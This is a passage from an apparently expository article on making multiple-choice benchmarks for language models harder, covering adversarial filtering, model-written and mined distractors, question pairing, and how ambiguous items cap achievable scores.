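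Making options harder can also change their length, which should be controlled. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) reports that models from 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o scored lower when a wrong option was made longer and higher when the correct one was made longer. Bayram's borrowed options average 18 characters and the originals average 24, so length gives a slight hint about which options were borrowed.

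Adding even absurd wrong options can lower a score. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) added city names to the four original options of each question in a biology test. Adding six cities lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value, so a model at 80% would drop to about 71%. Adding 22 cities lowered scores by 11% to 17%.

This looks odd beside Song and Park's experiment, in which small models scored above 98% when cities *replaced* the distractors. If a model dismisses each city 99% of the time, six of them should lower its score by only about 3%. The rest of the loss must come from something other than the cities' plausibility, such as the length of the list or its unfamiliar look. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation, since its models generally did best on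 tests with about as many options as their training questions had. Adding Kyoto and Minsk to the list would not make the test harder for a biologist, so a lower score on it is no sign that the model knows less biology.

### Replacing an option with "None of the above"

Another method replaces one option and keeps the list the same length. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) deletes one option from each question at random and adds "None of the above" at the end. The key stays the same unless it was the option deleted, in which case "None of the above" becomes the right answer. With four options, this happens a quarter of the time.

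They applied the method to six benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and ARC) and tested 18 open-weight models. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on average, with losses ranging from about 7 to 20 points across models. The ranking of the models also changed, and the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times larger, grew from 2 points to 12.

Such a drop reflects both what a model knows and how readily it rejects every option on offer. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 80 of 100 four-option questions, and the method deletes the key from about 25 questions, including 20 that the models know. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that chooses "None of the above" whenever the answer it knows is missing still gets 80 right. A model that never chooses it gets only the 60 whose keys it knows and are still listed, although both models know the same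 facts.

Elhady and colleagues cite research showing a similar reluctance in people, in which "None of the above" made test-takers less confident, so they avoided it even when it was right. Song and Park's "No Answer" experiment suggests the same reluctance in small models. The remedy is to report separate scores for the questions where "None of the above" is right and those where it is wrong. This distinguishes models that avoid the option, which will do badly only on the first group, from models that overuse it, which will do badly on the second.

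Step-by-step reasoning did not make the average drop much smaller. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, 14 of the models lost an average of 5.6 points when answering directly and 5.2 when reasoning first. However, reasoning was not the only difference between the runs. The direct runs also included five solved examples, usually with at least one where "None of the above" was right, while the reasoning runs included no examples. Losses also varied widely between models. With reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, but two models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5. Current frontier models reason far better than any of these, and Elhady and colleagues did not test closed models, so a 12-point drop is a poor forecast for a model released in 2026.

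The method is also more limited on long lists of options, because it deletes the correct answer less often. On MMLU-Pro, it does so in only about one question in twelve, counting the questions that Elhady and colleagues leave unchanged.

Replacing the correct option with "None of the above" doesn't work when that option is only the best of those offered, because the second-best option then becomes correct. Clinical questions about the most appropriate next step are often of this kind, so a doctor needs to review any such replacement in a medical exam. Elhady and colleagues trained a small classifier to find these questions and copied them into the new version unchanged. The classifier marked 20% of MMLU, 17% of MMLU-Pro and 3% to 5% of CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and ARC.

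In their check, the classifier caught almost 99% of these questions, but at least one doubtful case reached the prompt. The question in a solved example for ARC is which human activity will help decrease air pollution. The options are burning crops, driving a hybrid car, burning household garbage and "None of the above", which is the recorded answer. Driving a hybrid car is surely a defensible answer, at least for someone who would otherwise drive an ordinary car.

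### Joining two questions into one

Ivanov and Volkov also made questions harder by asking two at a time and requiring both answers to be right. In one format, the model sees each question with its own options and replies with two digits. In the other, each option combines an answer to the first question with an answer to the second. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" paired with "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" would have options such as "Canberra and Mercury" and "Canberra and Venus". Two questions with four options each give 16 combinations, so the chance score falls from 25% to about 6%.

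Part of the drop comes from having to get two questions right instead of one. If a model gets each question right with probability *p* and its mistakes on the two are independent, it gets both right with probability *p*². This is a good approximation when questions are paired at random, even if some topics are much harder than others.

| Accuracy on single questions | Expected accuracy on pairs | Relative drop |
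|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 81% | 10% |
| 80% | 64% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% | 40% |

A model at 90% should therefore fall to 81% even if it handles two questions as easily as one. Only a score below 81% suggests that pairing itself makes the questions harder. The table also shows why relative drops are misleading here. Ivanov and Volkov found larger relative drops in smaller models, but squaring alone would produce this pattern in weaker models.

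Evidence suggests that squaring doesn't explain the whole drop. Ivanov and Volkov still found large drops between their two formats when they scored each question of a pair separately, which removes the squaring. They also found that GPT-4o mini kept only a third of its original score on paired MMLU-Pro questions. Squaring alone would explain this if the model had started at about 33%, but they put the frontier models of the time at roughly 40% to 70%. This second finding is weaker evidence because GPT-4o mini was a smaller model and may have scored below that range.

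Unfamiliarity with the paired format explains some of the remaining loss. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions from another subject improved their scores, though four solved examples in the prompt made no significant difference. Ivanov and Volkov stress that the trained models still did worse on pairs than on single questions, but the squaring would cause that even if training had made the format completely familiar.

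The researchers then built a version of MMLU with both paired questions and ten options. Small models scored below 10% on it, and large ones scored within about 5 points of their MMLU-Pro scores. The match surprised Ivanov and Volkov, but the two tests may still measure different things. Squaring an MMLU score of 86%, to estimate how often a model would get both questions in a pair right, gives 74%, which was already in the range of MMLU-Pro scores for the best models of the time.

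Pairing questions lowers scores on a saturated benchmark but does not by itself make it better at separating models. If two models score 95% and 97% on 1,000 questions, their expected scores on 500 pairs would be 90.3% and 94.1%, so the gap nearly doubles. The standard error of the first model's score also nearly doubles, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, because there are half as many items and the scores are further from 100%. Any real gain would have to come from differences in how well the models handle two questions at once. Since every question keeps its old distractors, pairing also cannot show whether those distractors were too weak.

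### Choosing distractors that resemble the key

Choosing closer distractors is the most direct way to test that. The simplest rule is to choose distractors of the same type as the correct answer. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the type "city" allows Cairo and Paris, while the narrower type "Australian city" limits the choice to cities such as Sydney and Melbourne. Matching the type also keeps the correct answer from standing out as the only option of its kind.

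A finer measure uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can rank candidate distractors by how close their embeddings are to the key's. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions with closer distractors are harder. In its benchmark, models play a character, such as William Shakespeare, and must decline questions that the character could not answer. The paper compared the 20% of questions whose distractors were most similar to the key with the 20% whose distractors were least similar.

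All six models in this comparison did worse on the high-similarity questions. The difference was 1.8 points for a Qwen3 model, 4.3 for GPT-4o and 16.3 for a Llama model. The two groups contain different questions, so those with similar options may have been harder for other reasons. Many of the benchmark's questions also have a refusal as the right answer, so a wrong option close to the right answer may differ from one in an ordinary knowledge test. A clean test would present each question twice, once with wrong options similar to the right answer and once with dissimilar ones.

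A wrong option can also be too similar to the correct answer. The most similar text is often a paraphrase, which is also correct. Test builders therefore need an upper limit on similarity as well as a lower one, and should check on real models that each increase in similarity makes the questions harder.

A *knowledge graph* gives more control over how a distractor relates to the key. It stores facts as labelled links between things, such as a "capital of" link from Canberra to Australia. A program can then look for other cities linked to the same country. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph to generate whole questions. Its program retrieves Wikipedia passages on a topic, and GPT-4o-mini turns them into linked facts. The program then follows a path through the graph and writes a stem, a key and three distractors close in meaning. GPT-4o-mini also checks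 each item for faults. Level 3 questions use longer paths than Level 1 questions.

The researchers gave the items to a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters to see whether the distractors compete with the key. They recorded its accuracy and the *entropy* of its answer, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and about 1.39 when the probability is spread evenly over four. Unlike Song and Park's measure, entropy includes the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The table also gives GPT-4o's scores and human scores from a study.

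| Question set | Entropy | Small model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, Level 1 | 0.013 | 86.8% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| History, Level 3 | 0.049 | 66.3% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Biology, Level 1 | 0.019 | 86.2% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Biology, Level 3 | 0.028 | 66.5% | 87.1% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics, Level 1 | 0.023 | 84.3% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Mathematics, Level 3 | 0.083 | 79.0% | 86.4% | 89.4% |

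Amanlou and colleagues read the higher entropy at Level 3 as a sign of stronger competition from the distractors, but the values are too low to support this reading much. If the small model had split its probability evenly between two options on one in ten history questions, those questions alone would have raised its average entropy to 0.069. Its average at Level 3 was 0.049, yet it got a third of the questions wrong, so most of its mistakes must have been confident. Entropy also ranks the subjects in the wrong order of difficulty, since the small model did much worse on Level 3 biology than on Level 3 mathematics but had lower entropy on biology.

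The accuracy figures are better evidence. The researchers compared versions of their program with and without each part. Without the graph, the small model scored 98% to 100% on every set, whether or not the generator had Wikipedia passages or a check for faults. With the graph, its score fell to between 66% and 89%. Experts flagged 42 of 100 Level 3 history questions as off-topic when the program used the graph alone, and adding the check for faults cut that number to 9. The small model's accuracy stayed low after the check, so off-topic questions do not explain the drop.

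But the graph changed the stems too. A longer path requires more reasoning, and people also scored 6 to 9 points lower at Level 3, so these results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the distractors. Someone hardening an existing benchmark could use the graph only to replace the distractors and keep the stems and keys, but Amanlou and colleagues did not test this.

### Which method suits which purpose

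| Method | Best use | Where it goes wrong | Comparison to run with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add plausible options | Making elimination and guessing less rewarding | Negative stems and other questions with many right answers | The same questions with only the original options, in the same order |
| Add irrelevant options | Finding out whether a long list disturbs a model | Any claim about knowledge of the subject | Several shuffled orders |
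| Swap in "None of the above" | Testing whether a model notices that the right answer is missing | Questions that ask for the best answer | Separate scores for when the new option is right and when it is wrong |
| Join two questions | Testing whether a model can handle two tasks at once | Separating the top models, or testing the distractors | The square of the single-question accuracy |
| Choose distractors close to the key | Testing finer knowledge of the same fact | Distractors so close that they are also correct | The same stems and keys with distant distractors |

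## Wrong options written or chosen with the help of models

A distractor's closeness to the key only indirectly indicates whether it will mislead a model. Benchmark builders can instead try out candidates on a model and keep the ones that fool it, a method called *adversarial filtering*. They also have language models write distractors or, in a newer variant, collect the wrong answers that models give when they see no options. These methods can lower a score by tens of points while the stems and keys stay the same. But the size of the drop does not show its cause, and a distractor that fools one model may test the subject no better than the one it replaced.

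### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used adversarial filtering to build *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions about everyday events. Each stem is an unfinished video caption, and the correct answer is its real continuation. In one example, a woman takes a seat at a piano, then sets her fingers on the keys. People who write wrong endings by hand tend to leave patterns of style that a model can learn, so they had a small language model write 1,023 candidate endings for each stem. Most of these were on topic but made little physical sense.

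The filter gave each stem nine of these candidates and then repeated four steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test question, find generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and replace two of them with unused candidates that it rates higher.
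4. Start again with a new random split.

The classifier combined four simple models that used surface features such as length and common words, because the aim was to remove stylistic cues. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then rated the surviving endings, and the researchers dropped those that workers called gibberish or preferred to the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

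BERT, a language model released the same year, quickly closed the gap, scoring 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. It had largely learned to distinguish human writing from the output of one small language model. The filter's classifiers had been too simple to detect the differences.

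A stronger filter alone would not have kept SWAG difficult, because the method also needs a good generator of wrong endings. When the researchers filtered the same kind of endings with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell much below 75%, because too few candidates could pass for human writing. With endings from GPT, a better generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large, the bigger of two BERT models, to filter them. It also added how-to articles from WikiHow. Longer endings gave BERT more information, but they also gave people more chances to spot a mistake. Before any human checking, people got 93.5% on the how-to questions, whose endings had two sentences, and only 60% on the much shorter video captions. Replacing wrong endings that workers found realistic, over several rounds, raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%.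 BERT's scores also rose during the checking, so some of the earlier difficulty probably came from wrong endings that were reasonable answers.

On the finished set of 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The human score is based on the majority vote of five workers, which is usually more accurate than a single person. An older model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%, not far above chance (25%).

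The researchers estimated that matching people without better algorithms would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor. Models improved much faster than that. The small open models in Song and Park's experiment got most HellaSwag questions right, and more than half even with the stems hidden, so HellaSwag may now have the weakness its builders tried to remove. A filter can only remove cues that its model detects, and newer models may detect more. Leaked questions could also produce this result. Zellers and colleagues expected something like this, and recommended that whenever models solve the test, builders make a new version with the best available generator and filter.

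### The penalty for the filtering model

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that adversarial test sets guarantee poor scores for current models and obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure. For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a builder keeps only the questions that the first model misses, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 80%, though they are equally able. If their mistakes overlap, the second model's score falls too, so filtering can lower scores most for models closely related to the one used as the filter.

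Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a related method that removes whole questions and leaves the distractors unchanged, so their results are only indirect evidence about filtered options. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter on four datasets, then scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

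Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. On MNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Models built on the same base as the filter did much worse than they otherwise would have, and the ranking changed from one filter to the next. Some of these changes were probably noise, because a few questions can reorder 18 models whose scores all lie between about 35% and 45%. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

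The results were less extreme on the study's two multiple-choice datasets, which test everyday reasoning. Most models stayed well above chance, and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order depended on the filter.

HellaSwag partly answers the objection. BERT-Large had done the filtering and still came first, ahead of GPT, which scored 41.7%. The penalty was evidently too small to reverse that order, but BERT-Large's lead might have been wider on a neutral test. Zellers and colleagues also tried filtering with BERT-Base, a model a third of the size. Before human checking, BERT-Large scored 63% on the how-to questions filtered by BERT-Base, compared with about 41% when it had done the filtering itself. The 22-point difference reflects both any penalty for filtering and the easier distractors that a weaker filter leaves for every model.

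Another response is to filter the wrong options with a panel of models. *Proof2Hybrid* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a test of algebraic geometry in which each question shows six pieces of mathematics, two of them correct. Five models wrote the flawed ones by altering a condition, keyword or formula. Four different models then judged each flawed version three times, and the researchers kept it if 7 to 10 of the 12 verdicts called it wrong. They rejected versions with more than 10 such verdicts because the flaw was too obvious, and those with fewer than 7 because the models could not reliably see a flaw and there may have been none.

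If the verdicts were independent, a distractor that the judges recognise 95% of the time would have a 12% chance of passing this filter. The chance would be 80% for one they recognise 70% of the time, and 4% for one they recognise 30% of the time. The filter thus favours distractors that the judges find moderately difficult. It also discards genuine errors that the leading models of 2025 usually missed, the ones most likely to challenge later models. The best model scored about 60% on the finished test.

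A panel spreads the penalty over several models but does not remove it, and Peng and colleagues included their four judges among the models they tested. Anyone ranking models should filter with models that are not in the ranking, then check that the order stays the same with a different filter.

### Distractors that models write

Filtering requires a large supply of candidates, but a capable language model can write a few plausible distractors directly. Byun and Choi (*D-GEN*, 2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write distractors from a question and its key. They replaced the three distractors in every MMLU question with new ones and kept the stems, the keys and the overall distribution of key positions. They tested 21 open models on both versions, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with five, which gave 42 scores for each version.

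Accuracy fell by 5 points on average, and the ranking barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The Kendall correlation, which compares the scores pair by pair, was 0.94, so about 97% of the 861 pairs kept their order and roughly 25 switched.

Such high correlations are easier to reach when models differ widely, as these did, with scores from about 24% to 80%. Two models that are close together can still change places:

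| Model, with five solved examples | Original distractors | Rewritten distractors | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 79.9% | 73.3% | −6.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75.1% | 65.9% | −9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 68.2% | −6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.1% | 62.5% | −5.6 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24.4% | 23.4% | −0.9 |

Gemma-2-27B led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.9 points on the original questions but trailed it by 2.3 on the rewritten ones. Byun and Choi attribute some rank changes to sampling error, but a 2.3-point deficit is about four standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. A correlation of 0.99 across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence about the ranking of two leading models a point apart, which is the comparison that matters on a saturated benchmark.

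Byun and Choi also compared how evenly three larger models spread their probability over the four options. In 11 of 12 comparisons across subject areas, they found no significant difference between the original and new distractors. This is consistent with the new distractors being about as plausible as the originals, but does not prove it.

Some of the lost points may come from distractors that are also right. People rated how clearly wrong the program's distractors were on seven other kinds of task, and the scores ranged from 5.00 out of 5 in mathematics to 3.76 in commonsense reasoning. One question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The keyed answer is that she made up an excuse, but the program's distractors included "She got in trouble", which is just as plausible. The ratings did not cover MMLU, so they cannot show how much this affected the 5-point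 drop.

Results on image questions are similar to those of the MMLU comparison. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes AutoConverter, a program that turns open questions into multiple-choice ones and can also rewrite existing options. When its wrong options replaced human-written ones on three established benchmarks, a broad range of models scored about the same or lower. The researchers used it to convert or refine questions from 20 datasets, and people checked the results.

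Human judges can also find machine-written distractors harder than the originals. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026), GPT-3.5 wrote distractors after seeing five similar questions with their human-written options. Evaluators rated these 3.51 out of 5 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.28 for the original distractors. When the model also had to write out its reasons, the rating fell to 3.15. The study covered only 30 questions, and the ratings reflect how misleading the options looked to evaluators, not how often anyone chose them.

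Even with those examples, the model mostly wrote different distractors from the ones people had written. Its first suggestion matched one of theirs for only 20% to 35% of questions, depending on the dataset. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) reports a similar pattern when five newer models wrote new distractors for university exams and school-level science questions. The models' distractors resembled each other but generally differed from those written by people. Using several models to write distractors may therefore add less variety than a test builder expects.

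The source of the wrong options can also introduce a cue to the answer. Zotos and colleagues measured how prominent each option was in Wikipedia, without using the stem, and calculated how often the most prominent option was correct. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions where chance is 25%, choosing the most prominent option scored 34.0% with the human-written distractors, 39.0% with distractors from the largest Qwen3 model in the study, and 19.4% with those from GPT-OSS-120B. The stems and keys were the same in all three cases.

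### Turning models' mistakes into distractors

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real mistakes as distractors instead of having a model invent them. The benchmark has 6,077 questions about figures from cell biology papers published between 2011 and 2017. Level 1 questions require a conclusion from the displayed result, Level 2 questions require an explanation, and Level 3 questions require a testable hypothesis. Language models wrote the questions and reference answers from the papers. Each question has an open version and a six-option version, for which the chance score is 16.7%.

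The researchers produced the distractors in five steps:

1. Three models (HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5V-Turbo) each answered every question 12 times without seeing options.
2. A DeepSeek model graded the answers from 1 to 5, using the figure, the text around it and the reference answer. The researchers kept answers with a grade of 2 or lower and preferred mistakes that several models had made.
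3. Kimi-K2.6 rewrote up to five mistakes per question with as few changes as possible, so that they matched the key in length, grammar, units and detail.
4. A reviewer selected five distractors that were wrong, plausible, relevant and different from one another. Each had to be between 0.95 and 1.25 times as long as the key.
5. Three cell biology PhD annotators judged every item independently, and only items that all three approved entered the benchmark.

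The rewriting in step 3 matters because a model's raw answer might be recognisable from its style alone. The final audit kept 6,077 of 7,923 items, or 77%. All three annotators rejected 1,303, and they disagreed about the other 543.

In one item with mined mistakes as distractors, researchers pretreat cells with cycloheximide, a drug that stops cells making new protein. They then stimulate the cells, and the amount of a receptor protein called IFNAR1 falls. The question is how the fall would compare without the drug. The keyed answer is that it would be smaller, because the cells would replace some of the lost protein. All five distractors predict a larger fall, for slightly different reasons.

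These distractors are nearly the same mistake worded five ways, and the key stands out as the only option that predicts a smaller fall. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, predicted a larger fall when it answered without options but chose the key when given them. Li and colleagues picked this item as one of nine case studies, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### The same 300 questions with easier distractors

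To test whether this procedure beats simply asking a model for distractors, Li and colleagues drew 300 questions from the benchmark and had three models each write five new distractors per question, given only the stem and the key. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-6 Astra, then answered every version with the original figure. The key kept the same position in every version. The table also gives the equivalent *e*, the probability of eliminating each distractor.

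| Source of the distractors | GPT-5.6-sol's score | Equivalent *e* | Right only with these distractors | Right only with the released ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 87.7% | 0.95 | 111 | 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 95.3% | 0.98 | 120 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 93.3% | 0.97 | 116 | 8 |
| Released benchmark | 57.3% | 0.77 | | |

The model missed more than two in five of these questions with the released distractors, but it did so well with the directly written ones that the questions could have seemed nearly solved.

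The last two columns are the input to the *McNemar test*, which compares two results on the same questions. The Grok-4.6 row, together with the two scores, implies the following counts:

| | Right with released distractors | Wrong with released distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Right with Grok-4.6's distractors | 152 | 111 |
| Wrong with Grok-4.6's distractors | 20 | 17 |

The 169 questions on which the result stayed the same do not help to decide which version is harder, so the test ignores them. That leaves 131. If the two versions were equally hard, each of these questions would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a fair coin. We would then expect about 65 or 66 on each side, with a standard deviation of √131 / 2, or 5.7. The observed 111 is almost eight standard deviations above that. The exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least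 as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × Σ C(131, k) / 2¹³¹, for k from 111 to 131

Here C(131, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 131. The result is less than one in a million.

The test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the counts give its size, (111 − 20) / 300, or 30.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 23.8 to 36.7 points, obtained by resampling whole papers because questions about the same paper are not independent. The 20 questions that went the other way may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Grok-4.6 could also have written some defensible distractors, since it had not seen the figures.

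The drop was largest on Level 3 questions, which ask the model to choose a hypothesis. GPT-5.6-sol scored 91% to 99% on them with directly written distractors and 39.5% with the released ones. At the other two levels, the difference was 21 to 32 points. Mined mistakes may be especially misleading in hypothesis questions, but these questions are also the most likely to have more than one defensible answer.

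### Why the released distractors were harder

The three writers had less information than the procedure behind the benchmark, so Li and colleagues ran a follow-up that gave each writer equal evidence, adding the figure, its caption and the surrounding text to the stem and key. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite wrote one set of wrong options from scratch and another from the mined mistakes. Grok-4.6 joined GPT-5.6-sol as a second test-taker.

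| Distractors | GPT-5.6-sol | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, from scratch | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, from mined mistakes | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash-high, from scratch | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, from scratch | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Released benchmark | 57.3% | 48.3% |

Access to mined mistakes did not make the directly written distractors hard, so mining alone does not explain the difficulty of the released version. It lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score by only 3.7 points and Grok-4.6's by 2.7, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6-sol still scored 90.0% with the new distractors, 32.7 points above its score on the released version.

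Li and colleagues credit the rewriting, screening and audit, but they did not test the effect of removing each step. Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the released distractors, but the ones it wrote directly were easy, so its general writing skill is not enough to explain the difference. It may matter that Kimi-K2.6 changed real mistakes as little as possible, while Gemini-3.1-flash-lite used them as material for new options and could have lost what made them misleading. The audit is a less obvious cause, because removing items with faulty keys or defensible distractors should, if anything, make a test easier.

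The low scores are also unlikely to be a penalty specific to the models used for filtering, because both test-takers' scores fell sharply and neither was among the three models whose mistakes were used. The comparison does not rule out that the released set contains more distractors that are defensible answers than the directly written sets do.

Hard distractors did not make the figures essential either. GPT-5.6-sol scored 34.7% on the same 300 questions without the figures, about twice the chance score, so it could do better than guessing by using the stem, the options and what it already knew. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored 24.0% without the figures and 23.0% with them.

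On the full benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol led the 15 models tested with 55.1%. The multiple-choice and open versions gave similar rankings overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 across the 11 model versions that took both. Much of that agreement reflects the wide gap between proprietary models and small open ones. Among the four proprietary models, the Pearson correlation was only 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.6-luna on multiple choice, 49.4% to 43.7%, but scored lower on open answers, 2.68 to 3.16 out of 5. The same DeepSeek model graded the open answers and helped select the distractors, so the multiple-choice and open scores are not fully independent.

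### How experts did on the hard version

Three cell biology PhD annotators who had not worked on the audit scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7% on the 300 questions with the released distractors. The lowest score counts 17 missing answers as wrong; without them it would be 58.7%. GPT-5.6-sol's 57.3% is within the experts' range but well below the two better scores. This is very different from HellaSwag, where people rarely chose the distractors that misled BERT.

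The experts often disagreed about the answer. On the 283 questions that all three completed, two experts chose the same option 65.9% of the time, averaged over the three possible pairs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible above chance. Chance agreement here was about 17%, so

κ = (0.659 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.589

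A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The average combines different levels of agreement. The two higher-scoring experts agreed with each other on 88.0% of the questions, while each agreed with the third on only 54.8%.

The two better experts chose the same option on 249 questions, but one of them answered only 214 of the full 300 correctly, so they must have chosen the same option marked wrong on at least 35 questions. Unrelated mistakes would seldom coincide so often. The experts may have shared misconceptions or misread the figures in the same way, but some of these questions may have a wrong key or a second defensible answer, despite the audit.

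No expert answered the versions with directly written distractors. If experts scored about 95% on those versions, the released distractors would be lowering their scores by 20 points or more, and much of GPT-5.6-sol's drop would reflect a difficulty that people share. If they scored about 75% on both versions, the harder distractors would expose a weakness particular to models.

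## Checking that the harder questions still have one right answer

The question "Which city has been the seat of Australia's federal parliament?" has one right answer, Canberra, when the distractors are Cairo, Paris and Tokyo. If Tokyo is replaced with Melbourne, where the parliament sat from 1901 to 1927, the question has two right answers. A model that picks Melbourne then loses the point for a correct answer, so its score falls because of a flaw in the test.

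The closer a distractor is to the key, the more likely it is to be right for the same reason. Keeping the distractors that models pick adds to this risk, because models also pick options that are right. Suppose 5% of a test builder's candidate distractors are defensible answers, and a model picks a defensible one half the time and a truly wrong one 5% of the time. If the builder keeps only the distractors the model picks, about a third of them will be defensible, roughly seven times the original share.

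### The highest score a flawed test allows

Let *v* be the share of items that have two defensible answers, of which only one counts. A perfect solver gets every sound item right. On the others it has no reason to prefer either answer, so it picks the key half the time:

expected top score = (1 − v) + v/2 = 1 − v/2

If 10% of items have two defensible answers, the ceiling on expected accuracy is 95%, because even a model that knows the material has to guess which of the two is keyed. On an item with a wrong key, that model loses the whole point. If a share *v* of items have two defensible answers and another share *w* have wrong keys, the ceiling is therefore 1 − *w* − *v*/2.

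The formula gives an average, and individual scores vary around it by chance. On a test of 200 items, 20 of which have two defensible answers, the standard deviation of a perfect solver's score is about 1.1 points. Two perfect solvers could easily score two points apart, and a leaderboard would rank one above the other.

By the same arithmetic, ambiguous items can create an apparent competence gap even for a perfect solver. If every item has one defensible answer in the easy setting but 20% have two in the hard setting, a perfect solver scores 100% in the easy setting and 90% in the hard one. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the solver struggles with fine distinctions. In general, a perfect solver's gap is half the difference between the two settings' values of *v*.

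Many studies count defensible distractors instead of defective items, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose each distractor has probability *q* of being defensible, independently of the others. The perfect solver chooses evenly among the key and any defensible distractors, just as the guesser in the elimination formula chooses among the options that survive. The ceiling is therefore the same formula with *e* equal to 1 − *q*:

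expected top score = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / (Nq)

When 5% of distractors are defensible, the highest expected score is 93% with four options and 80% with ten. A weaker answerer who faces sound distractors but fails to eliminate 5% of them would get the same scores. We can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone, though they need opposite remedies.

### How often a hard distractor is also right

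Cloze questions, which ask for the missing word in a passage, allow a direct comparison of easy and hard distractors. Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, used English exams from Chinese schools to train a small Gemma model to write either kind on request. GPT-4o wrote distractors for comparison and judged whether each distractor fit the blank at least as well as the keyed word. The last two columns below show the results of the ceiling formula for a question with three distractors of the same kind.

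| Writer of the distractors | Invalid, easy | Invalid, hard | Ceiling, easy | Ceiling, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version of the trained model | 0.2% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 1.6% | 6.8% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 6.8% | 16.9% | 90.3% | 77.4% |

Hard distractors were invalid more often than easy ones, no matter who wrote them. At these rates, a perfect reader would show a gap of 7 points on the first two sets and 13 points on the third.

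Filtering did not remove the difference in validity between hard and easy distractors. Before training their model, Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to find distractors that could be valid answers, and they discarded 21% of the candidates. Among the distractors left in the training data, GPT-4o still judged 4.2% of the hard ones invalid, compared with none of the easy ones and 0.9% of those in the original exams.

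Five adult learners of English found fewer problems than GPT-4o did. They checked 25 of the trained model's questions and marked none of the easy distractors and 1.6% of the hard ones (two of 125 judgments) as invalid. But they were asked whether a distractor fitted the blank *better* than the key, so a word that fitted equally well did not count, although it would make the question unfair. Learners may also miss a second right answer that a fluent reader would notice. GPT-4o, however, may have been too strict, so the true rate for hard distractors remains uncertain.

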